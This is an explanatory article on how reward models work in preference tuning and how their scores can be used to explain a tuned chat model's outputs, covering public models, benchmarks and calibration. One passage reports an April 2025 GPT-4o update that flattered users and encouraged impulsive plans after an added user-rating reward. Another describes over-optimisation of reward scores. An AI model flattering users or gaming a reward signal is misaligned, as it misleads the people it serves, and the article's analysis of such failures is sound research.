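# Using reward models to explain the outputs of preference-tuned language models

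## What is a reward model, and why might it explain what a tuned model writes?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers train it on comparisons between responses, made by people or other AI systems, to give the preferred response the higher number. They mainly use it to turn a raw language model into a chat assistant. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the resulting language model is the tuned model.

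Reward models may also be useful after training. Anyone who has one can use it to score an answer that a chat model wrote and an alternative it might have written, and see which scores higher. Many reward models are public, including those of the OpenAssistant project, so this does not require access to a company's systems. Whether the scores explain why the chat model wrote one answer rather than the other is harder to determine, and depends on how the scores were used in training.

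### How preference tuning works

The process starts from a pretrained model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Such a model can continue almost any passage, but continuing text is a different task from doing what a user asks. The best-documented early attempt to get a pretrained model to do what users ask is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail.

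They first hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model usually serves as the reference model, which stays fixed while later training keeps the tuned model close to it.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked four to nine of the models' responses. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt with a label for the better one, so a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives a simple example. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The labeler picks a response explaining that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones over one saying that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff".

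One reason to ask people to compare answers, rather than mark each out of ten, is that their marks can be inconsistent. In early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked for absolute scores and found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores.

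The reward model then learns from the pairs. It is normally a language model altered to output a single number. Ouyang and colleagues took the fine-tuned model, removed the last layer, which predicts the next token from the network's internal state, and trained the network to output a score instead. In the notation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the insides of reward models, the score is r = w·h + b, where h is the list of numbers that makes up the network's final internal state, w is a learned list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Everything the network has computed about the prompt and the response affects the score only through this weighted sum. The reward model can be much smaller than the model it helps to train. OpenAI used reward models with 6 billion parameters throughout, even to tune the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

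The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make higher-scoring responses more probable. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this step and no human labels, because the reward model's scores replaced the labelers' judgments. Developers can repeat the last two steps, collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers and training a new reward model on them. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the untuned one with 175 billion.

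### From comparisons to a score

A pair says only which response won. To get from there to a number, developers use a statistical model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength, and it assumes that the chance of one item beating another is its share of their combined strength. A neural network's output can be negative, so the usual form writes the strength of a response as the exponential of its score:

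P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(x, y₁)) gives the expression on the right.

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. A gap of 0 means even odds. A gap of 1 means that the first response should win about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that only the gap matters, because adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift their scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero.

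Training consists of choosing the network's weights so that these probabilities fit the labels. For one preference pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where y⁺ is the response that the labeler preferred, y⁻ is the one that the labeler rejected, and log is the natural logarithm. In words, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeler's actual choice. If the explanation of blue light scores 2 points above the vague answer, the loss is about 0.13. If the two score the same, it is 0.69, and if the vague answer is ahead by 2 points, it is 2.13. Averaged over all pairs, a low loss means that the scores usually put the preferred response on top, and by a margin that suits how often labelers make such a choice.

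Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". For example, it ignores how strongly a labeler preferred one response to the other, so a slight preference and a strong one get the same label. Meta added a margin to the loss for strongly preferred responses when it trained Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

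### What the tuning step maximises

If reinforcement learning pursued the score alone, the results would be bad. Ziegler and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which the reward was a classifier's estimate that a passage sounded like a positive product review. They expected unconstrained training on this reward to yield incoherent text, and so they subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model. The objective in general use has the same form:

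maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The tuned model is π and the reference model is π_ref. E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, which is the average score of the tuned model's responses to the training prompts. This term pushes the tuned model towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For each response the tuned model writes, we divide the probability the tuned model gives it by the probability the reference model gives it, then take the natural logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, and it is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. The weight β sets how strongly departures from the reference model are penalized, so a larger β means less change. For example, if β is 0.1 and a response has become ten times as probable as it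 was under the reference model, the logarithm is about 2.3 and the response's score is reduced by 0.23 points.

The penalty keeps the tuned model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). A reward model learns from a limited range of responses, and far outside that range its scores can keep rising while true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. In their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because they asked people to judge only its style. The reward therefore may not explain every quality of a tuned model's answer, since some can come from the reference model instead.

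Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. A reward is still implicit in the probabilities of the tuned model and the reference model.

### Why the score might explain an output

If a reward model's scores shaped a language model during tuning, they may explain why the tuned model now favours one output over another. Suppose a tuned model opens its answers with a compliment and the reference model did not. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers with the compliment than to the same answers without it, then the scores would have encouraged the habit during training, which makes them a candidate cause to test.

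A chat model does not normally use a reward model while it writes. The reward model's scores were used earlier, during training, to adjust the chat model's weights. They can therefore explain an answer only to the extent that the effects of that training are still visible in the chat model's behavior.

Developers believe that the rewards used in training influence what a model writes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that the behaviour of the models in ChatGPT depends on which rewards the company uses to train them and how much each reward counts. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes its models' habit of mentioning goblins in metaphors to one of the "many small incentives" in training.

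Reward models are also practical to study. To learn what a chat model tends to do, a researcher has to prompt it, collect long answers and interpret them, and a slightly different prompt may change the result. A reward model takes any text and returns a number, so a researcher can write two responses that differ only in, for example, political viewpoint and compare their scores. *Why reward models are key for alignment*, an early 2024 post in the newsletter Interconnects, called this "an entirely new angle to audit" language models and complained that most developers treated reward models as by-products of training. Christian and Kirk (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, still found reward models "relatively understudied", although these are the networks that turn human value judgments into numbers.

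### What people prefer, what scores highly and what the model writes

How highly the reward model scores a text, whether people like it, and whether the chat model will write it are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. The experiments above show that the answers can differ.

There is no single body of opinion for a reward model to learn. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method fitted GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and those labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, which asked for the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labelers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on one of the summarisation tasks. Even one person's preferences may not fit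 on a single scale. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that preferences drift during labeling, depend on framing, have many dimensions, and can be circular on complex questions. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of scores will reproduce all three choices.

Labelers' choices can also differ from what the researchers wanted. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisation models that mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, and the researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the fault was in the labels, since the reward model had learned the labelers' preferences and the tuned model had learned to satisfy them.

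A reward model learns its labels imperfectly, so what it scores highly can differ from what labelers prefer. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on new comparisons, the models predicted the choices of the labelers who had supplied their training data 72% of the time, and those of other labelers 70% of the time. That is respectable given how often people disagree, but the models still got more than a quarter of the choices wrong. Different reward models can also make different errors. Christian and Kirk compared ten public ones and found substantial differences between models trained for similar purposes. A reward model will also score text that no labeler would have compared. The Interconnects post reports the scores one model gave as it was fed a sentence a word at a time. "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.3, but adding a comma and "what" lowered the score to −0.2, a drop that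 should not be read as a human preference.

The tuned model's outputs depend on the reference model, β and, to some extent, luck, as well as on the score. Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same β but different random seeds could end up at quite different distances from the original model. Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning of their main models to stop them from getting worse at standard language tasks, so the reward was not the only influence on those models' weights.

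Many current systems are trained with several rewards. OpenAI rates ChatGPT's answers in training for qualities including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. One of the changes in the update was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. A researcher who scored the update's answers with the primary signal alone would probably have seen low scores for flattery, which would not have explained why the model flattered users.

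For this reason, the most informative scores should come from the matched reward model, the one used to train the model under study, together with any other rewards used in that training. Outsiders can rarely get the matched reward model. In early 2024, Interconnects counted only about ten public reward models that could be run, and none came from a leading laboratory.

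## Which reward models are public, and what were they trained on?

Dozens of reward models are now public, and a researcher who wants to explain a chat model's answers has to choose one. A reward model's scores depend on which comparisons it was trained on, who made them, and which language model the developers started with. Developers usually give these details in a model card, a short description published with the model's files. The most useful fact for explaining outputs is which chat models, if any, the developers tuned with the reward model, but this can be harder to find.

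### The OpenAssistant data

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to build an open chat assistant when companies kept much of their human feedback data private. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset the project released, which has 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. More than 13,500 volunteers contributed, and people submitted all but 8,576 of the messages. The project searched for phrases such as "as a large language model" and banned volunteers who pasted in answers from ChatGPT, but some machine-written text may remain.

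The messages form conversation trees. One volunteer writes an opening prompt, others write competing replies as the assistant, and others continue the conversation from those replies. Most of the trees can't be used to compare replies, because more than 52,000 of the 66,497 contain only an opening prompt that nobody had yet answered. Only 10,968 trees are complete.

Volunteers saw two or more replies to the same message and ranked them in order of preference. Under the guidelines in the appendix to *OpenAssistant Conversations*, they were to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, and to mark down replies that lacked adequate warnings, were badly formatted or buried the answer in unnecessary detail. They were to rank an admission of ignorance below a correct answer but above a wrong one, and to ignore both length and their own beliefs. If a reward model trained on these rankings gives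 a reply a higher score for including a caveat, that may simply reflect the volunteers' instructions.

The project's settings called for three rankings of each set of replies. Volunteers often disagreed, so the project merged their rankings with ranked pairs, a voting method Tideman proposed in 1987. Suppose two volunteers rank three replies in the order A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three prefer A to C and B to C, but only two prefer A to B. The method applies the largest majorities first, so it places A and B above C, then A above B, which gives A, B, C. It skips any majority preference that contradicts the order built so far, so it produces a consistent ranking even when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

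The merged ranking does not record how close the vote was, so a reward model trained on it treats a reply that won two votes to one the same as a reply that won unanimously. The project turned each merged ranking into all its possible preference pairs, as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT, and trained with the same loss.

Köpf and colleagues report that 89.1% of the 270 annotators who answered a survey identified as male, and that their median age was 26. The survey was advertised on the project's Discord server, so these figures probably fit the most active volunteers better than the rest. Those volunteers matter most because a small number of people contributed a large share of the data. The human preferences in this dataset are therefore largely those of young men who followed open-source machine learning in early 2023. Most messages are in English or Spanish.

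### Which OpenAssistant reward models used it

OpenAssistant's reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2 is widely used, with almost 19,000 downloads in a single month, but it was not trained on any of this data. It is named after DeBERTa, a text-reading network from Microsoft. The project last updated the model on 1 February 2023, about two months before the dataset came out, according to a listing on Hugging Face, the site where most open models are published. The model's card, *Reward model trained from human feedback*, lists four other training sets and the model's accuracy on held-out pairs from each.

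| Training set | What the pairs compare | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Answers to questions, written by an OpenAI model that could search the web | 61.57% |
| Summarisation | Summaries, from OpenAI's early work on human feedback | 71.47% |
| Synthetic | Machine-generated answers to instructions | 99.88% |
| Anthropic HH | Chat replies, compared for helpfulness and harmlessness | 69.25% |

Guessing would score 50%. The results on the summarisation and Anthropic sets are respectable, given how often people disagree about such pairs. The 99.88% on the synthetic set is less impressive because, according to the card, the preferred answers probably share a surface pattern that makes them trivial to spot. If the model learned to reward that pattern, it may also reward it in other text. Part of a reward gap used to explain outputs could then have nothing to do with what people prefer.

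OpenAssistant's own rankings went into a separate series, the oasst-rm models, which start from EleutherAI's open Pythia language models. Even these did not learn from the rankings alone. The card for OpenAssistant's *Pythia 6.9B Based Reward Model* lists a mixture:

- the project's own rankings in English, Spanish, German and French
- comparisons from WebGPT and from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset
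- a tenth of the Anthropic set and a tenth of the summarisation set
- half of HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible ending for a passage

HellaSwag labels endings as right or wrong, so that part of the mixture trained the model to recognise plausible continuations rather than to judge which of two chat replies people prefer.

OpenAssistant tried several starting models for its reward models. Its *Report (draft)*, on the experiment-tracking site Weights & Biases, concludes that the choice of starting model affected a reward model's accuracy more than settings such as the learning rate did.

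Köpf and colleagues point out a further limitation of the OpenAssistant reward models, which were trained on volunteers' rankings of messages written by people. The InstructGPT reward model was trained on OpenAI contractors' rankings of model outputs, the kind of text it would later have to score. The OpenAssistant reward models also had to score model outputs, but language models often make different mistakes from the volunteers. For example, a language model can produce a long, fluent and neatly formatted answer that is false, and careless volunteers probably wrote few of those.

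This mismatch may have weakened the project's tuned models. Reinforcement learning did not improve them as uniformly as it had improved OpenAI's. One tuned version of LLaMA, Meta's language model, got a higher chat rating than a version with only supervised fine-tuning (1068 against 979) but did worse on a coding test (0.15 against 0.20). Köpf and colleagues suggest that ranking human-written messages explains part of the difference. They had not tested this but planned to do so by collecting rankings of their models' outputs. In any case, a researcher who scores a current chat model's answers with an oasst-rm model is applying it to text quite unlike most of its training data.

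### How RewardBench tests reward models

Until 2024 there was no standard way to compare reward models. Developers mostly tested them on held-out pairs from older preference datasets, where disagreement between annotators limits accuracy to 60–70%. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a benchmark built mainly from pairs in which one answer is better for a verifiable reason, such as a bug or factual error in the other.

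The procedure is simple. The reward model scores the better answer and the worse answer separately, and it passes the item if the better answer gets the higher score. Its accuracy is the share of items it passes, so guessing scores 50%. The items fall into five groups:

- **Chat** has 358 pairs in which one answer is clearly more thorough or correct.
- **Chat Hard** has 456 pairs with subtler differences, including polished answers to a slightly different question.
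- **Safety** has 740 pairs that test whether the model prefers a refusal to a harmful answer, and a helpful answer to a needless refusal.
- **Reasoning** has 1,431 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematics or code.
- **Prior Sets** has about 17,200 pairs from older preference datasets, and counts half as much as the other groups because its labels are noisy.

Lambert and colleagues chose pairs in which the better answer is about as long as the worse one or shorter, so that a reward model could not do well just by favouring longer answers. They tested more than 80 models. The table gives their results for the OpenAssistant models and for the top-ranked model at the time, ArmoRM, which is based on Meta's Llama 3.

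| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 69.5 | 88.5 | 48.7 | 65.3 | 77.5 | 65.3 |
| oasst-rm-2-pythia-6.9b | 62.2 | 92.5 | 37.3 | 57.7 | 58.6 | 68.0 |
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model | 54.3 | 83.2 | 22.8 | 75.1 | 34.0 | 58.4 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

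The best OpenAssistant model is *oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b-epoch-2.5* (2023), although it is only about a fifth of the size of the 6.9-billion-parameter one. The DeBERTa model is barely better than guessing overall, and it picks the wrong answer more than three times out of four on Chat Hard and about two times out of three on Reasoning. Guessing would be wrong only half the time, so the model must be responding to something that the worse answers in these groups tend to have. On Chat Hard that could be polish. Its scores are therefore a poor guide to whether an answer is correct, and a large reward gap is not reliable evidence of quality.

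### The newer public models

The best reward models soon came close to full marks on parts of RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, so they are unlikely to be in a reward model's training data. For most prompts, the reward model scores four answers and passes if it gives the only correct one the highest score, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Reward models score about 20 points lower on this test than on the original.

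The overall score is the plain average of six parts. Four test whether the reward model can detect factual errors, wrong mathematics, unsafe answers and off-topic answers. Another tests whether it can judge if an answer follows precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u. The last, Ties, uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well on Ties if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. This spread matters for explaining outputs because if a reward model happens to score "red" well above "green", tuning may teach a chat model to say "red". The reward gap would then explain a choice that has nothing to do with quality.

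Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, from the AI company Skywork, had the highest published score, 84.1. It scored 98.4 on staying on the question but only 66.3 on precise instructions, though that was still the highest in the table of leading models. Some of the closest overall scores came from general language models that Malik and colleagues prompted to act as judges, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 79.5. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory where most of the benchmark's developers work, also trained and released reward models, the best of which scored 76.1. No OpenAssistant model is among the leaders.

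Many of these newer models rely less on human judgment than OpenAssistant's did. Malik and colleagues used two collections for training. One is the preference data behind Tulu 3, Ai2's openly documented chat model. It contains about 270,000 pairs of answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the preferred answer in each. The other is a set of 80,000 pairs that Skywork selected from existing datasets for its earlier reward models. A reward model trained on the Tulu data predicts which answer GPT-4o would prefer, which may differ from what a person would prefer.

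Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, including some that started from the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu model and were trained on the Tulu data, the Skywork data, or both. The best one trained on the Tulu data scored 74.3 on factual errors and 71.3 on staying on the question, while the best one trained on the Skywork data scored 62.9 and 93.7. Combining the data gave 73.3 and 88.9, close to the better result in each case. So two public reward models with the same starting point can disagree about an answer simply because one was trained on pairs that favor factual accuracy and the other on pairs that favor staying on the question.

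The starting model also affects the reward model, much as OpenAssistant's draft had found. With the Skywork data, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored 71.6 on mathematics, against 60.7 for the one built on Tulu. Qwen's chat models are strong at mathematics, and the skill seems to carry over to the reward model. Some of a reward model's preferences about values may come from its starting model in the same way.

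### Matched and unmatched reward models

The matched reward model is the one whose scores were used to train the tuned model. Any other reward model is unmatched, even if the same team trained it from the same starting model on the same preference pairs.

Benchmark results are little help in finding the reward model that matches a chat model. They measure how often a reward model picks the better answer, but explaining the chat model's outputs requires the scores that shaped it, right or wrong. Suppose a chat model gives polished answers to the wrong question because its developers tuned it with a reward model that scored such answers highly. That reward model's scores would explain the fault. The top model on RewardBench 2 would give the same answers low scores, which correctly identifies the fault but does not explain where it came from.

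To check such an explanation, a researcher also needs the reference model, to see what changed during tuning. Few developers release all three models. The clearest example comes from cleanrl, an open-source reinforcement learning project, which has published a fine-tuned reference model, a reward model and a tuned model for summarising text at each of three sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters), all built on Pythia. The common pattern in the file names suggests that each reward model was used to train the tuned model of its own size, though this is worth confirming in the training code. A researcher can repeat an experiment at all three sizes, but only on summaries, which are a small part of what a chat assistant writes.

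OpenAssistant provides a matched set of models for chat. The project used reinforcement learning to tune a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, whose Hugging Face card names the fine-tuned model it started from and the reward model. The reward model, andreaskoepf's *oasst-rm-2-pythia-1.4b-10000*, is public under a permissive licence and has only 1.4 billion parameters.

In the model card for its better-known 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, OpenAssistant explains how to reconstruct the weights, which Meta's licence did not allow it to distribute directly, but does not name a reward model. Köpf and colleagues do not name one either when they describe the training recipe. According to the project's draft report, OpenAssistant chose the Pythia series for its reinforcement learning, so the reward model was probably one of the Pythia ones, but these documents are not enough to establish which.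 Anyone who scores this model's answers with an oasst-rm model should therefore treat the reward model as unmatched. The DeBERTa model is an even less likely match.

Ai2's OLMo 2 family has a similar gap. The card for allenai's *OLMo-2-1124-7B-RM* lists a base model, a fine-tuned model, a DPO model, a final chat model and a reward model, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters, but it does not state that the reward model's scores were used to train the final model. None of the listed tuning stages clearly depends on the reward model. DPO does not use a reward model, and the last stage rewards the model for answers that a program can verify, such as the result of a sum. The reward model therefore cannot be called matched just because it is in the same release.

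For a model tuned with DPO, the closest thing to a matched reward model is the reward implicit in the probabilities of the tuned model and its reference model. The calculation works only with the right reference model. When Lambert and colleagues substituted a similar but incorrect one, accuracy on RewardBench fell to about the level of guessing. They also found that some developers do not document which reference model they used. Even with OLMo 2, where every stage is public, a user could pick the wrong file. Ai2 retrained the tuned models after finding a mistake in how they split text into tokens, and in January 2025 it released the new versions under the old names. The originals are still available with "-preview" added to their names, and mixing the two versions would pair a tuned model with the wrong reference model.

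## How are two outputs scored and compared, and what do the numbers mean?

Scoring a response takes only a few lines of code. Preparing the text correctly and choosing what to compare the score with are harder, and a mistake in either can produce a large reward gap unrelated to why a chat model wrote what it did.

### Scoring a response

A comparison between a tuned model and its reference model has six steps:

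1. Choose a prompt.
2. Sample several responses from the tuned model and several from the reference model, with the same settings for both.
3. Put the prompt and each response into the exact conversation format that the developers used to train the reward model.
4. Run the reward model on the prompt and response together.
5. Record the number it returns.
6. Compare that number only with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

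A high score for a tuned model's answer proves little without scores for the reference model's responses, which might be just as high.

The format in step 3 differs even between reward models from the same project. OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model takes the question and the answer as two separate texts. OpenAssistant's 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model needs a single string: a marker that opens the user's turn, the prompt, an end-of-text marker, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the response, and another end-of-text marker. Many newer reward models come with a chat template, a small script that adds the right markers.

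The DeBERTa card includes an example in which a user who has just come out of jail asks for suggestions about their future. One reply says it is great to hear that they have been released, and the other tells them to go back to jail and calls them scum. The card's code scores each reply with the same question and checks whether the kind one scores higher, which it does. The card does not give the two scores.

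Comparing the scores of a kind reply and an abusive one is a reasonable check that the reward model can tell them apart, but it would not explain much about a chat model. Neither reply contains a suggestion about the user's future, and the two differ in length and vocabulary as well as kindness, so the comparison can't show which difference produced the gap in scores. A researcher has to change one feature at a time to find out.

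### Why only the gap has meaning

Suppose a reward model gives two responses to the same prompt scores of 2.1 and 0.4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap of 1.7 means a predicted chance of about 85% that a labeler would prefer the first response. Scores of 12.1 and 10.4 would give the same prediction because the gap is the same.

Training cannot tell these two cases apart, even if the added constant differs from prompt to prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, give a short proof. Let c(x) be any number that depends only on the prompt, and add it to every score for that prompt, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For any preference pair,

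r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = [r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

A reward model could add 10 to the scores of all answers to cooking questions and subtract 3 from the scores of all answers to programming questions without changing its training loss or how it ranks the answers to each question.

A single score, such as 2.1 or a negative number, does not show whether a response is good or bad. It is also not the probability that the response is correct, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

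Some reward models, such as ArmoRM, learned from ratings of single responses instead of comparisons. Their training penalizes scores that are too high or too low overall, which pulls the average score for each prompt towards the average rating. This makes the overall level of their scores more meaningful, though it is still only an estimate.

### Comparing scores across prompts and reward models

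In practice, the level of a reward model's scores for a prompt is partly predictable from the prompt itself. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) had five chat models each answer 4,000 prompts 32 times, and averaged each chat model's scores for each prompt. They then predicted these averages with a simple linear model given only the prompt. For OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model, the predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variation between prompts, depending on the chat model. Some of this variation could reflect real differences in quality, since chat models answer some questions better than others. But some could be an offset that the reward model adds for the topic, and the scores alone are not enough to separate the two.

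Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used reward models to score HelpSteer2, a public set of responses that people had rated for helpfulness. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the scores of six reward models, but for almost none of the variation in the human ratings. In a larger group of 17 reward models, every one gave lower average scores to responses to longer prompts, although people rated these responses about as helpful as responses to shorter prompts. Someone comparing raw scores might therefore wrongly conclude that a chat model does badly on long prompts.

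The usual way to remove the offset is per-prompt centring, which subtracts an average score for the prompt from every score on that prompt. This leaves the gaps between those scores unchanged, but it also removes any real difference in quality between prompts. To measure the effect of losing that difference, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six reward models to select the best 30% of responses from HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in which the quality of responses varies between prompts. With raw scores, the selected responses had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33 out of 4, against 2.83 for a random selection. Centring the scores first lowered the average by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

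So centring is a poor choice for picking the best responses from a large mixed collection. But it keeps the information needed to explain why a model wrote one response and not another to the same prompt, because that depends only on the difference between their scores.

Gaps from different reward models are not comparable either, because each model has its own scale. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, measured how much scores changed when they swapped "he" for "she" in sentences about people at work. The average change was 26.975 for the reward model Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM. They attribute the difference to the models' scales, not to a bias thousands of times greater. To compare reward models, they counted how often each one gave the higher score to one version, since the count does not depend on the scale.

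### Reading a gap as a probability

The 85% in the example above is a prediction, and it can be wrong. A reward model is calibrated if labelers choose the higher-scoring response in 85% of the pairs for which it predicts 85%, and likewise for every other probability.

A reward model can rank responses well and still be badly calibrated. If every score tripled, the ranking would not change, but a gap of 1.7 would become 5.1 and the predicted preference would rise from 85% to over 99%. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to get the order right.

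Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the pairs into bins by predicted probability and find the difference in each bin between the average prediction and how often the higher-scoring response actually wins. They then average these differences, giving more weight to bins with more pairs. If the average prediction in a bin is 85% but the higher-scoring response wins 70% of the pairs, the error in that bin is 15 percentage points.

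In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to public reward models on RewardBench 2. The more accurate models were generally better calibrated. Calibration tracked accuracy most closely on safety and relevance to the question, and least closely on mathematics and following precise instructions. They suggest that a reward model's confidence is a weaker guide in mathematics because one slip can make an answer wrong, whereas safety and relevance are matters of degree. These results concern how well a score gap predicts which answer is correct, which may differ from how well it predicts which answer people prefer.

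A researcher with some labeled pairs can correct a badly scaled gap. *WildReward* (2026) uses a standard method called Platt scaling:

confidence = σ(a × gap + b)

a and b are fitted to the labels. When half of a benchmark's pairs were used for fitting and half for testing, the calibration error was only 2.76%. If the two responses are in no particular order, b should be zero, because otherwise the probabilities before and after swapping them would not add up to 1. The correction may fail on prompts unlike those used to fit it.

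Even a well-calibrated gap is an estimate from limited data. Some reward models therefore output a range, as *RewardUQ* (2026) describes. One common method is to train several scoring layers on top of the same language model and measure uncertainty by how much their scores disagree. Suppose the two scores in the example were 2.1 ± 0.5 and 0.4 ± 0.5. The smallest plausible gap would be 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.7, and the largest would be 2.6 − (−0.1) = 2.7. The predicted preference would then lie between 67% and 94%.

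Calibration is essential for estimating how many people would prefer one answer to another, but it matters less for working out what tuning encouraged. If the matched reward model is overconfident, its exaggerated score gaps are part of the explanation, and correcting them would hide how strongly tuning favored some answers over others.

### How format and wording change a score

A reward model returns a score even for badly formatted text, so formatting mistakes are easy to miss. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested what happens when the marker at the end of the response is missing. Normally, pairing a response with an unrelated prompt lowered its score by more than three standard deviations in most of the reward models they studied. Without the end marker, this drop shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five models that use one, so the scores depended much less on whether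 the response fitted the prompt. This is probably because these models compute the score from their internal state at the last token, and removing the marker changes which token is last. Leaving out the earlier turns of a conversation also had a large effect, moving the score of the final response by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations in all 17 models tested.

Cut-off text is another problem that is easy to miss. Scoring code often discards text beyond a maximum length, which can remove the end of a long response and its end marker. The chat model may also have reached its own limit and stopped mid-sentence. Such cutoffs can affect one side of a comparison more than the other. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated 3,246 responses with two chat models, 172 reached the limit, 142 of them from the same model. A lower average score for that model could partly reflect missing endings.

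The responses also have to answer the prompt. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested whether reward models score morally acceptable actions above unacceptable ones. At first, the prompt asked whether an action was acceptable, and the response was a description of the action. INF-ORM-70B, a highly ranked reward model, scored the acceptable action higher only 39% of the time. When the prompt instead asked for a description of an acceptable action, the figure rose to 99.6%. The first result came from the mismatch between prompt and responses, so it isn't evidence that the model prefers immoral actions.

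Some changes in score come from the computation alone. Ghazaryan and Dönmez rescored identical text with a different batch size (the number of texts processed at once), which changes how the computer rounds its calculations. In the pronoun test, this reversed between 2% and 20% of the preferences because the gaps in score were so small. Scoring the same texts twice with different batch sizes takes little compute and helps show which gaps are too small to interpret.

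In the largest study of wording, *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, then checked whether reward models still preferred the better one. The changes included paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and irrelevant phrases.
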